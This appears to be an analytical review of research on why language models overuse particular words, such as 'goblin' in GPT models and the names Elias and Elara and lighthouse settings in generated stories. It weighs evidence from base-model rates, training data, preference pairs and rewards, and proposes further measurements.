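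Outsiders had trouble reproducing the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports tests of five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with ten runs per prompt. When asked for a creature beginning with G, with no standing instructions, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times and the other models never did. With the Codex instructions, which ban talk of goblins, GPT-5.4 gave that answer three times and GPT-5.2 once. None of GPT-5.5's ten answers about fantasy and adventure mentioned a goblin. The post took these results as evidence against the idea that human feedback produced the goblins. However, zero in ten is compatible with any rate up to about 31%, and naming a creature is a different task from choosing a metaphor in a playful explanation. LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, reported that the pattern did appear in its own traffic, where it used no instruction against goblins.

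The missing measurement is how often the base model mentions goblins in a matching context. OpenAI could give the base model behind GPT-5.4 a few example conversations in a nerdy, playful voice that mention no creatures, count the mentions of goblins in its continuations, and repeat the test with plain-spoken examples. If goblins were far more common after the playful examples, that would point to a latent link that the reward then strengthened. If they were equally rare after both, the case for an introduced preference would be much stronger. Running the same test on the checkpoint from just before the Nerdy reward would show what the earlier stages of post-training had added.

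### Lighthouse keepers in four models

Hamilton and Mimno gave four models five nearly identical prompts, such as "Write a story." and "Tell me a story." The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3. Each model answered each prompt 1,000 times, which produced 20,000 stories totaling 12.8 million words.

The researchers then extracted the characters' names, their occupations and the settings, and selected the 11 most widespread words. These core words are the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven occupations including "keeper" and "clockmaker", and "lighthouse". At least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories, and "lighthouse" alone appears in 51.2%. More than half of Claude's stories are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

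Human writers use these words far less often than the models do. "Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words in a collection of 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, compared with 2,428 times per million in the generated stories. Rates are similarly low in stories that people posted to a writing forum on Reddit. The remaining question is where in training the models' overuse arose.

Hamilton and Mimno could search the training data of only one of the four models, Olmo 3. The headline rates combine all four models, but an appendix gives Olmo 3's rates separately. The table shows occurrences per million words.

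| Word | All four models | Olmo alone | Olmo's pretraining fiction | Olmo's post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 893 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 6,626 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 85 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 1,959 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| conductor | 96 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 7.5 |

The ratios differ considerably between the first two columns. "Mara" is about 240 times as common in the pooled output as in Olmo's post-training fiction, but only 4 times as common in Olmo's own stories. The ratio for "Elias" falls from 46 to 17, while the ratio for "Elara" rises from 11 to 61. "Conductor" is less common in Olmo's stories than in its training data, so Olmo doesn't overuse the word.

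The lighthouse setting is more consistent across the models than the names are. Gemini uses "Elias" nearly 10,800 times per million words, and GPT-5.4-Mini uses "Mara" almost as often. Claude mentions lighthouses the most of the four models but rarely uses any of the three names. Hamilton and Mimno found these words in preference data and suggest in their abstract that all current models have probably learned from that data. Shared data could explain the lighthouses, but it doesn't easily explain why the most common name differs from model to model. Training on the same data might lead different base models to use different names, but only an experiment on several base models could establish this.

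### What Olmo's training data can explain

The name "Elara" is 90 times as common in post-training fiction as in pretraining fiction, while "lighthouse" is only about twice as common. A model that imitated the post-training stories perfectly would use "Elara" only 108 times per million words and "lighthouse" only 10 times. Olmo's rates are far higher for both, so imitation of the average post-training story explains little of its use of either word.

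The average story may be the wrong comparison, however. Hamilton and Mimno found that much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some is adult content. A user who requests a story about a cartoon character has already supplied the name and usually the setting. Stories that answer an open request such as "Write a story" are the relevant ones, and the core words could be much more common in them. Counting the words in those stories separately would be a simple addition to the study.

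"Elara" probably entered the post-training data from other chat models. The name occurs only six times in 272,600 human stories from Reddit, or 0.03 times per million words. About three quarters of Olmo's post-training stories derive from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Olmo may therefore have learned some of its vocabulary as GPT-5.5 did, from examples that an earlier model wrote.

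Hamilton and Mimno also counted core words at each stage of post-training:

| Stage | Stories | Stories with a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The text gives a total of 3,053 stories with a core word, but the stage counts add up to 3,010. Either total is about 4% of the 78,958 stories.

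SFT supplied 70% of the stories with a core word, so the rising shares don't mean that DPO and reinforcement learning were mainly responsible. The table describes the training data, not the model's output, so it can't show when Olmo started to write about lighthouses.

The figure for reinforcement learning seems to depend on a single dataset. Hamilton and Mimno list 1,650 stories in one instruction-following set, of which 20.4% contain a core word, and 1,751 stories in a general reinforcement learning mix, of which 1.9% do. Together, the two sets have 3,401 stories, about 370 of them with a core word, which almost exactly matches the totals for the stage. It is also unclear how these stories affect the model, since reinforcement learning may use stored text only as a prompt.

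For DPO, the researchers counted core words only in the accepted response of each pair, so their figure of 8.0% doesn't show whether the pairs favour these words. If 8% of the rejected stories also contain a core word, the pairs as a whole don't favour them. If only 2% do, the odds of finding a core word are about four times as high in accepted stories, which would suggest that the pairs push the model towards these words. If more than 8% do, that would suggest the pairs discourage them.

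Hamilton and Mimno conclude that Olmo learned these stories from about 3,000 examples, and that small datasets can have a disproportionate effect when combined with powerful training methods. They did not test whether those examples were necessary. Olmo might write the same stories without them, either because the base model already tended to write such stories or because something else in the data taught it to.

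They also speculate that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves inoffensive stories about lighthouses. This could contribute, but for elimination alone to raise the share of stories with a core word from 3.8% to 88.3%, training would have to remove 99.5% of all other stories. Many of those would be harmless, since stories with a core word don't dominate even the generic fiction topics.

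### What the base model would write

"Elias" occurs only 4.0 times per million words of fiction in the pretraining data. The base model could still have a latent preference for the name, because a name that is rare in fiction overall can be likely in a particular kind of story.

Suppose that one story in 1,000 is an old-fashioned tale set in a remote place, and that the hero is named Elias in 5% of these tales and 0.01% of all other stories. About one story in 6,700 would then have a hero named Elias. A chat model that answered every request with such a tale would name 5% of its heroes Elias, more than 300 times the overall share, without any change in how it chooses names. If Elias were also the most likely name in these tales, sharpening could raise its share much further.

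The classifier that separated fiction from other text adds some uncertainty to the pretraining rates. On a test set with equal amounts of fiction and non-fiction, a quarter of the texts it labelled as fiction were something else, and the proportion would be higher in a collection where fiction is rare. These errors lower the measured rate of a fictional name, but they can't account for the whole difference. Even if only a tenth of the text labelled as fiction were fiction, and that tenth contained every "Elias", the rate in real fiction would be 40 per million words, compared with 893 in Olmo's stories.

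Measuring the base model directly would be more informative than refining the corpus counts. A researcher could cut human stories just before the first character's name and record the probability that the Olmo 3 base model assigns to "Elias", "Elara" and a few hundred other names. "Lighthouse" could be tested the same way, with openings cut just before a building or place is named. Repeating the test on story openings written by a chat model would show how much the results depend on the type of story. If "Elara" ranked first among names in those openings, even at 3%, sharpening would be a plausible explanation. If it ranked two hundredth, the preference probably came from the post-training data or reward.

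Counting "Elias", "Elara" and "lighthouse" in stories from each checkpoint would show when the words became common. Karouzos and colleagues already sampled stories from the Olmo 3 base model and its successive 7-billion-parameter checkpoints for their diversity study, so the count requires no new training. Another test would replace those words with other names and settings in the 3,000 or so training stories and retrain the model. Of these measurements, only this one could show whether the training stories caused the habit.

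Olmo has another advantage for this work because its published checkpoints don't change, while commercial models can change without notice. Wu and colleagues report that Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a less repetitive version in September 2026 but kept the same name for developers. Anyone repeating the story experiment on such a service might be testing a different model.

### Later work on character names

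Later in the year, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) published a larger study of the same names, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. They collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models, aiming to make the names more varied without retraining the models. They credit Hamilton and Mimno with an "end-to-end attribution" of the lighthouse pattern to its source documents, but a count of documents cannot establish that much.

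Their study does not supply the missing measurements. It does not include a model straight from pretraining, compare training stages or count names in training data. In its comparison of reasoning modes, "base" means a chat model with its reasoning switched off, not a base model in the sense used here.

One of their experiments bears on whether training favoured particular names. They gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it to avoid them. Across 19 models, the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, but new favourites appeared. Google's Gemma 3 27B had named 68 characters Tiber in about 200 stories, and after the ban it named 44 characters Hemlock.

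A reward that favoured only a few specific names would not explain why other names become dominant once those are banned. The result fits better with a general tendency of chat models to concentrate on a few choices, as sharpening would produce. But it is weak evidence, because the ban also changes the prompt. The share of characters in English stories whose names appear in a US register fell from 52% to 20%, so the models did not just switch to the names they would normally use next most often. The ban even changed whether Llama 3.3 70B named its characters at all. Without the ban, the model used proper names in only 12% of its stories, but with the list in its prompt it named 78 characters Zorvath. A cleaner test would block the names during sampling and leave the prompt unchanged.

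Olmo may have learned its favourite name, "Elara", from a Qwen model. Qwen 3 32B wrote the preferred answer in about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, and "Elara" was the most frequent name for the text versions of two later Qwen models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Qwen 3.6 35B. However, Mozo Quesada and colleagues did not test Qwen 3 32B itself. The smaller model that wrote the rejected answers might also use "Elara" just as often, in which case DPO would not be expected to favour the name. Counting the name in both the preferred and rejected answers would show whether this explanation is worth pursuing.

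### The tests each investigation ran

The table sets both investigations against the tests described in the earlier sections.

| Test | OpenAI on "goblin" | Hamilton and Mimno on the core words |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the base model | No published figure, so a latent link between playful prompts and goblins remains possible | No samples from the base model; low corpus rates do not rule out a preference in matching stories |
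| Comparison with human text | None published | Rates far above those in novels and Reddit stories, which establishes overuse |
| Prediction from sharpening alone | None | None |
| Demonstrations | Many creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data, which supports inheritance from earlier models | Core words in 3.0% of SFT stories, so imitation of the average story explains little |
| Preference pairs or reward | Higher scores for creature words in 76.2% of datasets, which is good evidence of a push | Core words in 8.0% of accepted DPO stories, with no count for rejected ones, so a push is neither supported nor excluded |
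| Output during training | Similar relative growth with and without the Nerdy prompt, which supports transfer but does not prove it | Output from the finished model only, so the stage of the rise is unknown |
| Retraining with one change | None reported; OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together | None, so it is unknown whether the 3,000 or so stories caused the habit |
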